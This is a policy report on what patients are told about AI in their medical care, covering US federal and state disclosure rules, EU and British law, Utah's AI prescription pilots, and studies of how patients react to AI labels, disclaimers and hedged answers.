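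Lawyers who advise device companies found important gaps in the paper. Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative AI products are devices at all, so many developers still can't tell whether it would apply to them. The paper also doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how its two axes relate to the three existing device classes. Lenz thinks the FDA should first have explained how makers are to set standards for a product whose answers vary.

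The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. That would make labeling more important, because patients would be using a device whose weaknesses the maker was still discovering. Lenz has seen the agency hesitate over similar trades and doubts it would make this one. Some of the monitoring might also require new legal powers, according to Lenz. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later.

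### The federal model card and its removal

Many risk scores never go through the FDA, so hospitals have depended on another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), for information about them. ONC certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. ONC's HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools, starting January 1, 2025 (ONC, 2023).

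HTI-1 requires a vendor that offers a predictive tool in certified software to manage the tool's risks and show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the attributes cover, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance and the plan for monitoring it. The attributes are for the people who use the software at a hospital or clinic, and the rule does not require anyone to show them to patients.

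In December 2025, less than a year after these requirements took effect, the office proposed dropping them. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule was released on October 26, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removes only 14 criteria but abolishes the source attributes completely, along with the duties to manage risk and keep the information up to date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few parts that take effect on January 1. Until then, vendors must still display the attributes.

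The office's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarizes them, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The office also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers many changes unrelated to AI. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule in general terms.

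The first reason is accurate, and even critics of the rule accept it. A doctor seeing a patient is unlikely to read 31 items about a readmission score. But The Regulatory Review argues that the cards were mainly for others, such as the staff who buy software and check that it complies with the law. They can read a card once and decide for everyone whether to switch a tool on. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same argument.

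The third reason is weaker. Many tools inside the health record are exempt from FDA review, so the agency can't require labels for them. The discrimination rule does apply, but it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination that results from the tools they use. That will be harder if vendors no longer have to reveal which patients were in the training data. The Regulatory Review describes HTI-1 as the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified records, which more than 96% of US hospitals use.

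California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised a similar objection while the rule was still a proposal. His letter of February 27, 2026, compared the model card to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026), and HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that he urged federal officials to reconsider. Few shoppers read nutrition labels closely, but a company that must print the amount of salt has a reason to use less of it. The comparison is apt in that respect, and the letter's opponents might agree. There is little evidence on whether model cards had a similar effect on vendors in the short time they were compulsory.

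Information about a tool's funding can matter as much as information about its accuracy. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. HTI-1 would not have applied to the pilot, which is not a tool inside a health record, but the pilot shows why a hospital would want to know who pays for a tool and what the vendor gains from its answers. The public learned about the vendors' problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

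Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into each purchase agreement and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power. Because most hospitals with predictive tools get at least some of them from their records vendor, one vendor's decision to stop publishing its cards could affect many patients.

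Vendors may also leave their existing cards on the screen, because the new rule doesn't forbid them. That could be worse than removing them, because vendors would have no duty to update them. A card from 2025 could remain after the vendor had retrained the tool, and a hospital might rely on subgroup figures for a version it no longer had.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to reduce a device's risks as far as possible and tell users about those that remain. The instructions must include these residual risks and any information about them that someone should pass on to the patient. US labeling for software that only doctors use rarely includes warnings meant for patients. The EU regulation does not specifically require accuracy figures for subgroups, so a maker might disclose that its skin device can miss melanomas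 but not that its accuracy differs between the scalp and the back.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes most medical devices that an outside body must assess. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what known or foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy, and what risks could arise from normal use or predictable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. The maker must give this information to the "deployer", such as a hospital, but Article 13 itself gives patients no right to see it.

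Unlike the FDA's draft, Article 13 is binding law, but it does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these devices, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to postpone it to August 2, 2028. Article 13 might never apply to them directly, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and regulate their AI through device law.

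In Great Britain, makers still follow device regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU directives. These require instructions and warnings, but they contain no list for AI comparable to the FDA's draft or Article 13. In 2024, the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage makers to share known biases, gaps in the evidence and other limits, but they are voluntary, so a British family doctor who wanted the scalp figure might have to ask the maker for it.

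## What do statutes require patients to be told about AI in their care?

Most US statutes require doctors or hospitals to tell patients that they use AI, and little else. As of early December 2026, no state appears to require anyone to tell patients how accurate a tool is, which patients it serves badly or how it is known to fail. California comes closest with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, which requires developers to inform hospitals and clinics but doesn't require them to pass the information on to patients.

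Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare as of May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so states have passed their own laws. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted more than 280 state bills in the first half of the year, of which 33 had become law in 22 states by about the end of July. Many of the new laws concern insurers or companion chatbots, and only a few affect what happens in a consultation.

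### The main state laws

AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces a law on messages that generative AI writes to patients. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* covers practitioners who use AI in diagnosis, and the state's HB 149 covers health services that involve an AI system. Utah's law covers conversations with generative AI, Illinois's covers therapy, and Rhode Island's covers software that writes up visits.

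| Law and start date | Who must speak | What they must say | When | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Generative AI produced this message, and here is how to reach a human | Start of a letter or email; throughout a chat or video; start and end of a call | A licensed clinician read and reviewed the message; scheduling and billing | Action by the state licensing authority or medical board |
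| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner uses AI | Not specified | None | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if knowing, $250,000 if the violator used health data for profit; possible loss of license after three violations |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | Providers of health services that involve AI | The patient is interacting with AI | By the date of service | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation left uncorrected after 60 days; more if the provider can't correct it |
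| Utah AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | Licensed professionals, for high-risk uses such as medical advice | The patient is interacting with generative AI | Start of a conversation, or before a written exchange | Software that identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Illinois HB 1806 (August 2025) | Therapists who use AI in sessions they record or transcribe | The therapist uses AI, and for what purpose; the patient must consent | Beforehand, in writing | Religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials | Up to $10,000 per violation |
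| Rhode Island visit-notes law (June 2026) | Providers who document visits with AI | AI documents the visit | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| California SB 503 (January 2027) | Developers of decision-support AI with a known or foreseeable risk of bias | Risks, limits and test methods, to the hospital or clinic only | On request or at sale, and after major updates | Some tools that a hospital builds for itself | None in the law itself |

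Texas HB 149 has the most detailed rules about the form of disclosure. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, providers must disclose AI use in writing. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that the wording must be plain and conspicuous, and that patients must receive the disclosure even when the use of AI is obvious.

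Rhode Island's law has almost no detail. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) counts 43 words in the operative section, which prescribes no wording for the notice. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists the penalty as "Not Specified". The Senate sponsor says in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients will be able to opt out. But the section gives them no such right, so a patient who objects to the software may have to rely on the clinic's goodwill.

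Louisiana has required a similar notice since August 2026, as Manatt Health reports. Therapy patients in some states are entitled to more. Maine and Colorado passed laws in 2026, modeled on Illinois's, that require written notice and consent when AI records or transcribes a session. Therapists in Maine must also explain how the company will store the session data, whether it will train AI on them and when it will delete them. These disclosures protect privacy, but a therapist could comply with all of these laws without mentioning that note-writing tools sometimes invent things.

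### When a clinician reviews the AI's work

California's AB 3030 does not apply once a licensed clinician has "read and reviewed" a message. The exception makes some sense, since a doctor who checks and sends a draft takes responsibility for it. It also gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians check AI drafts. But the law doesn't define an adequate review, so a doctor who skims forty drafts at the end of the day could presumably rely on the exception.

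Texas SB 1188 requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and, separately, to tell patients about the AI. Rhode Island also requires both review and disclosure for visit notes.

The Texas approach is better when the patient knows something the reviewing clinician may not, such as which drugs she takes or what she told the doctor. A notice might prompt her to look for mistakes. California's exception for reviewed messages lets providers omit that notice, even when the clinician has missed an error. UC San Diego Health's notices name both the software and the physician who reviewed the message, which is more than AB 3030 requires.

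### What the woman with the spot would hear

Suppose the woman with the spot on her scalp lived in Texas. The family doctor used AI for diagnosis, so SB 1188 would require him to tell her. The law sets no wording or timing, so a sentence in the registration form might be enough. He would not have to mention that the device misses more melanomas on the scalp.

In the other four states, she would probably be told nothing. California's AB 3030 would not apply, because the device rates photographs and the doctor gave her the result himself. Illinois's law covers only therapy, and Utah's would not cover a patient who never interacted with generative AI. Rhode Island's covers only the documentation of visits. Data Protection Report points out that a provider there can use AI to read X-rays without telling anyone, and the same presumably applies to photographs of skin.

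A patient who uses a chatbot at home might be told no more than she would be in a clinic. Manatt Health counts twelve chatbot laws that states enacted in 2026, most of which require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes that state's law, which will require a reminder at the start and every three hours. The law covers companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship, so it may not apply to a general chatbot that answers a question about a mole. Even if it did, she would be told only that she was talking to AI, which she already knew.

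Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

### Laws that mention bias or limits

California's SB 503 is the clearest exception to the pattern. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) requires developers to describe a tool's "known or reasonably foreseeable risks", its training data and how they evaluated the tool for "performance, limitations, and mitigation of biased impacts". They must update this information when they materially change the tool.

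The law takes effect four days after the federal requirement for model cards ends, so at least in California, it will replace some of the information hospitals are losing. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the law because developers are generally unwilling to provide this information.

SB 503 applies only to tools with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", meaning harm to people because of a legally protected characteristic such as race or sex. The prostate software that was wrong more often for Black men would clearly qualify. The skin device's weakness on the scalp would not bring it under the law, because the location of a mole is not a protected characteristic. But if the device were also less accurate on dark skin, the developer would have to describe its risks in general, which should include the scalp figure.

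The surgeon might still not learn about the prostate software's error rate. SB 503 requires the hospital to monitor the software and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce the risk of bias. Warning surgeons would be an obvious step, but the law doesn't require it. Another bill, AB 2575, came closer to requiring a warning. Its April 2026 version would have given clinicians a written notice about decision-support systems their employers supplied, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) records that the governor vetoed the bill on September 30, the day he signed SB 503.

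The governor also signed AB 1979 that day. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics must make sure that clinicians can exercise independent judgment when they use decision-support AI. They also may not let AI perform on its own a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. AB 1979 does not add any new notice for patients.

In Rhode Island, if a therapy patient mentions using AI on her own, her therapist may offer guidance on its "risks, limitations, and safety" but doesn't have to, according to Nixon Peabody. The therapist also has no duty to discuss the limits of the AI that the practice itself uses. In Utah, a company that offers a mental health chatbot can gain a legal defense partly by filing with the state a policy that describes the chatbot's abilities and limitations. Users may never see that policy.

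Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further. As PYMNTS described it, a hospital would have had to explain AI's role in a decision that harmed a patient's care, say what data the AI used and offer an appeal. The hospital would not necessarily have had to say how often the AI was wrong. The law never took effect. According to Manatt Health, the company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, the US Justice Department supported the suit, and the legislature replaced the law in May. The new version exempts healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all its requirements.

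### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI that would otherwise conflict with its licensing rules, under agreements that set conditions such as physician review. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, has such an agreement, and Manatt Health reports that an AI-based psychiatry company signed another in March 2026.

Doctronic's program lets the AI send prescription renewals directly to pharmacies only after physicians have reviewed the first 250. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the program to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. State officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but they promised to consult the board about future healthcare agreements. As of early November, a clinician still had to authorize each request, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine*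 (2026).

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, allows AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do limited harm.

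The public dispute about Doctronic has been much more about who reviews the AI's decisions than about what patients are told. Utah's general disclosure law calls for telling patients that they are dealing with generative AI, but it would help them more to know what stage the program has reached, because the stage affects when, or whether, a physician reviews the AI's decision. A physician approves the prescription for Nolla's 50th patient before she receives it. The 300th patient may start treatment before a physician reviews the decision, and the 600th may never have a physician review it.

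That could affect what a patient does. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, as saying that a patient's latest lab values might call for a change in medication. A woman renewing a blood pressure drug would have good reason to mention last week's abnormal potassium result, or to call her doctor, if she knew that no clinician would check the renewal.

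The early stages also leave some uncertainty about how safe the AI is. Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 renewals. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate $r$ is then the value that satisfies

$$(1-r)^{250} = 0.05,$$

which is about 1.2%. After only 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit is about 3%. A company could honestly tell the next patient that physicians had found no serious errors so far, but it would mislead her if it implied that the rate was zero.

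### What patients can learn under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act require information to be given directly to the people AI affects. Article 50 requires providers of AI that interacts with people to make sure those people know it is AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This requirement has applied since August 2026. It covers chatbots, so its effect on patients is similar to that of Utah's law, but it probably doesn't cover an email that AI drafts and a doctor sends.

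Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other users of certain high-risk AI systems to tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask the hospital for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027.

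Both articles apply only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk through product safety law instead. So neither the woman with the spot nor the man with the borderline biopsy could use Article 86 to ask about the software in their care.

Suppose triage software in an emergency department ranks a man with an infection as non-urgent, a nurse follows the ranking, and he becomes much sicker while he waits. Under Article 86, he could learn that the nurse relied on the software and that his normal pulse was a main reason for the low ranking. He takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and can hide a fast pulse, a warning sign of serious infection, so he might then realize what went wrong.

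That explanation would be more useful than anything US patients can demand under the state laws above, but he would get it only after the harm. It also would not have to cover the software's accuracy or whether its maker already knew that it underestimated patients on beta-blockers. Even if the maker had told the hospital about that weakness, Article 86 would not clearly require the hospital to tell him.

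### Should disclosure be left to the states?

The main argument against leaving disclosure to the states is the cost of complying with many different rules. Anderson told hospitals to expect "a patchwork" for the next one to two years. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) warns national companies to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks. A telehealth company with patients in Texas, California and Rhode Island might need a different notice in each state for the same kind of visit.

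Patients could also lose from differences between state laws. The cheapest way to comply everywhere may be one broad statement that "we may use AI in your care", which patients would see so often that they stopped reading it. And a patient's right to know that AI helped diagnose her shouldn't depend on which state her doctor works in.

The best argument for state laws is that without them there may be no law at all. The federal government has just abolished its model card requirement, and Epstein Becker Green thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws soon. States also license doctors, so they already have boards that can discipline those who ignore a disclosure rule. They can try different approaches too. For example, California exempts reviewed messages, while Texas has no such exception. But comparing these approaches won't teach us much unless someone measures what patients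 understood, which none of these consultation laws appears to require.

Federal pressure on the states has been growing. Manatt Health describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. Under that bill, Texas could probably still require doctors to disclose their use of AI. SB 503, the only one of these laws that requires anyone to disclose a tool's limits, would be more vulnerable because it regulates developers.

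Dividing disclosure rules between the national government and the states would make more sense than leaving them all to either one. The skin device misses the same share of scalp melanomas in Houston as in Providence if the patients and cameras are similar, so it would be wasteful for each state to write its own rule about what the maker must reveal. A national rule could require makers to publish such figures, and states could decide what doctors must then tell their patients.

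## What do patients want to know, and how do they respond when told?

Most patients say they want to know when their care involves AI. But people usually trust the same advice a little less when researchers tell them AI was involved. Warning people that an answer may be wrong can help them reject wrong answers, but many still follow wrong answers despite the warning. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments with invented cases, so we can learn little from it about what patients do when they are ill themselves.

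### How many patients want to be told

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 72% thought it extremely or very important for healthcare providers to tell them about using AI in their care, and 7% thought it unimportant. About 80% wanted to know if AI analyzed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results. Fewer wanted to know if it took notes during an appointment (72%), ordered refills (64%) or handled scheduling (56%).

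Mello, Char and Xu's framework would probably not require a hospital to tell patients about scheduling software, because its errors would seldom hurt anyone. More than half of Americans in a Pew survey wanted to be told anyway. But Pew did not ask them to give up anything in return, such as five minutes of their appointment, which made it easy to say yes. The survey is better evidence of which uses matter most to people than of how many notices they would read.

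Only 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were unsure. Some of those who said no are probably wrong, since most US hospitals use predictive tools. Of the 16%, only 22% (about 3.5% of all adults) felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used AI. When asked about their say over whether providers use AI, 63% of adults wanted more and 21% were comfortable with what they had.

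The answers varied by race. For AI that makes a diagnosis, 86% of White adults wanted to be told, compared with 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults. More Black adults than White adults said no (18% against 7%) or were unsure (15% against 7%). Pew Research Center doesn't explain the difference. Pew asked about the use of AI and not about its errors, and several documented performance gaps affect Black patients, so a hospital would be wrong to conclude that Black patients need fewer warnings.

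There is much less evidence on whether patients want to hear about errors or bias in particular. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge a chatbot's answers to medical questions. In optional comments, some wanted chatbots to state their limits more openly, especially in serious cases, and some worried about bias. Two language models extracted these themes and no person checked the results, so we can't tell from them how common such views are.

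### How people react to learning that AI was used

Being told that AI wrote a message made patients only slightly less satisfied with it in an experiment at Duke University Health System. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 1,455 members of the system's patient advisory committee, who were sent invented exchanges between patients and their doctors' offices. In each exchange, a patient asked about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor or GPT-3.5 wrote the reply, which was labeled as a doctor's, labeled as AI's, or left unlabeled. The researchers assigned labels regardless of who wrote the reply, so some were false, but this let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

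Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a doctor's label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. 78% of participants were satisfied with messages labeled as AI, compared with 81% for unlabeled ones. The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more in messages about a possible cancer than in those about a refill. The participants had volunteered to advise the hospital and most had a college degree, so other patients might react more strongly.

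Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording doesn't mention AI, and it credits the doctor with writing text that software may have drafted. How much patients like a disclosure is therefore a poor guide to how informative it is.

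The effect was larger when researchers asked people whether they would follow the advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people in two experiments read identical answers to four medical questions, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. The second experiment measured willingness to follow the advice, and both AI labels lowered it by at least 0.31 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.31, a randomly chosen person who saw the doctor label would be more willing than one who saw an AI label about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the labels made no difference.

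Crediting a doctor as well as the AI did not restore trust. People rated answers with that label as no more reliable than answers credited to AI alone. The joint label was the accurate one, because a physician had edited a ChatGPT draft of every answer.

A doctor's reputation may suffer even if the doctor uses AI only for administrative work. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment with 1,276 US adults, average willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 points for a physician described without AI, 3.32 for one who used it for administration, and 3.16 for one who used it for diagnosis. The difference between the two uses was not statistically significant, although Americans told Pew that they care more about being told of AI use in diagnosis than in office work.

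This reaction also occurs outside medicine. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied people who disclosed using AI for tasks such as communication, data analysis and art. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Saying nothing is also risky for a hospital. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes the use of AI, according to a University of Arizona summary. Exposure is fairly likely because medical records can reveal the use of AI, as the plaintiff in the Sharp HealthCare case says his did.

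Some newer experiments had less negative results. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician as more expert when AI automatically checked the scan than when the technician worked alone or had to ask the AI for help. They may have seen the automatic check as a routine safeguard and the request for help as a lack of skill. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures lowered readers' trust in news articles, depending partly on how detailed the disclosure was.

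The content of advice may matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible if they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect. This is worrying, because wrong advice can seem intuitive. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, a chatbot told a user with symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, which sounded like common sense for a headache.

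Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may mind less as they get used to AI, but that doesn't seem to have happened yet. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, 2026).

Less trust is not always a bad result. If a tool is often wrong for a particular patient, she ought to trust it less. But "AI helped with this" gives her no way to tell good advice from bad, so she may discount both.

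### Do warnings stop people from following wrong answers?

In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they use AI chatbots. Chatbot users already know they are dealing with AI, so they learn something new only if they are told about its errors. For most chatbots, the warning has been a short line such as "AI can make mistakes", although some companies have been dropping their medical disclaimers.

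More detailed warnings lower trust further. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the short warning quoted in the title or a series of cards. Each card described one risk of language models, gave an example conversation about health, and explained what was wrong with the answer. Everyone then read the same five conversations with a chatbot. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the short warning and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models cause these errors made no significant difference.

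On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health questions, which the researchers had also hoped for. People who scored higher on a two-question quiz about AI reported more confidence if they had seen the cards. Those who scored lower lost more trust but gained no confidence. A warning like this could make someone who knows little about AI more suspicious of every answer without helping them spot the bad ones.

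The study can't show whether the short disclaimer helps, because every group saw at least a disclaimer or the cards. It also didn't test whether anyone stopped following wrong advice.

Denecke and Gabarron came closer to testing this. Their study used 15 chatbot answers, of which five were wrong and seven had a disclaimer. The disclaimer made no consistent difference to how many people would seek a second opinion. The share ranged from 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from 41% to almost 90% without one. The 89% was for an answer that wrongly said heartburn is never dangerous, but people may have been reacting only to the obviously bad advice and not to the disclaimer. A subtler wrong answer blamed a headache with visual disturbance on eye strain or dehydration, and 36% thought it was accurate.

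This is weak evidence against disclaimers. The answers differed in many ways besides the disclaimer, everyone saw them in the same order, and no clinician checked which were right. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers were ineffective, but it surveyed only 52 people and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers.

A warning attached to a particular answer has more effect. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and all participants could look things up elsewhere. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so right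 answers had them as often as wrong ones.

The table shows how often participants ended up with the wrong answer. A higher figure indicates over-reliance when the AI was wrong and under-reliance when it was right.

| What participants saw | Participants' errors when the AI was wrong | Participants' errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| AI answers, none with a hedge | 67.0% | 11.5% |
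| "I'm not sure" group: answers without the hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| "I'm not sure" group: answers with the hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers without the hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers with the hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both hedges reduced over-reliance, but about half of participants still followed a wrong answer despite an explicit warning. They would have done better on those questions without the AI. These figures come from an exploratory analysis with only about 100 people in each group, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the "I'm not sure" hedge improved accuracy overall. Participants who saw it got 72.8% of all questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. The impersonal hedge brought a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

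These results also suggest why a warning on every answer might do harm. Within the "I'm not sure" group, the hedge prevented 8.4 errors per 100 wrong AI answers and caused 3.0 errors per 100 right ones. If the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, hedging every answer reduces total errors only when

$$8.4(1-a) > 3.0a, \quad \text{that is, when } a < 0.74.$$

The limit for the impersonal hedge is about 0.57. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would therefore cause more errors than it would prevent. This calculation is rough, and it treats all errors as equally bad. When a patient is deciding whether to call an ambulance, a few unnecessary calls may be acceptable if one more emergency is caught. But in general, the more accurate a chatbot becomes, the more it needs to limit its warnings to the answers that are likely to be wrong.

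An older experiment about shopping found a larger benefit from a warning of that kind. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people chose between products with the help of a language model that got one important figure wrong, a car's cargo space. Highlighting that figure as uncertain more than doubled the share who chose correctly, and accuracy stayed high on tasks where the model was reliable. People could see exactly which figure to doubt and could check it by asking another question. Patients often can't check an answer themselves. The woman with the spot on her scalp could not look up whether it was cancer, so a warning would help her only if she could get a dermatologist to examine it.

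### What people say, understand and do

People can want information and still dislike receiving it. A patient may want to know about a cancer diagnosis even though it will make her miserable. The lower satisfaction at Duke is therefore consistent with Pew's survey, in which 72% wanted disclosure. If hospitals judged disclosure by satisfaction scores, they would tell patients less than most say they want to know.

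Answers to questions about trust also predict behavior poorly. At the end of the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. Those who had seen the AI label were less willing to follow the advice, yet 18.5% of them saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those who had seen the doctor label and 22.9% of those who had seen the label naming both. None of these differences was significant. Saving a link takes little commitment, but it is one of the few measures of behavior in these experiments.

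Kim and colleagues found the reverse in their experiment. The "I'm not sure" hedge made participants agree with the system's answers less often, but it had no significant effect on how competent and honest they believed the system was. A study that measured only those beliefs would have missed the hedge's effect.

Participants' sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. On average, they somewhat agreed that they had a good understanding of what the AI's answers were based on and when they might be wrong. This was true even of those who saw no hedges, who answered incorrectly on two-thirds of the questions where the AI was wrong. Participants also seem to have overstated how much they checked. They said they used their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles.

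Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. Just over half (102 of 186) thought it had been unable to answer the question, which is a good reason to check its response. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human. People who think a warning is there for legal protection have little reason to act on it, and patients may well see hospital disclaimers that way.

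None of these experiments followed patients making decisions about their own illness. Most participants at Duke were patients, but they were rating messages addressed to someone else. A person with chest pain might take a warning more seriously than a paid volunteer, or might be too frightened to think about it.

### Telling patients about a gap that affects them

No published study appears to have measured what patients do when told that a tool is less accurate for people like them. Researchers have tested general warnings, hedges on single answers, and labels that mention AI. The man with the borderline prostate biopsy would instead need to hear that the software's "aggressive" ratings are wrong more often for Black men.

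Nobody knows how the patient would react. He might sensibly ask for a second reading of his scan. He might also refuse an operation he needs, or conclude that the hospital gives Black patients worse care and stop going. Neither the doctors who fear the worst of these reactions nor the advocates of disclosure have direct evidence of how patients would respond.

The existing experiments are a poor guide to how patients would react to learning that an AI performs worse for their demographic group. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in how people reacted to AI labels, but a label saying that AI wrote a message applies equally to everyone who receives it. Patients told of a performance gap that affects their own group may hear it as one more case of medicine failing them.

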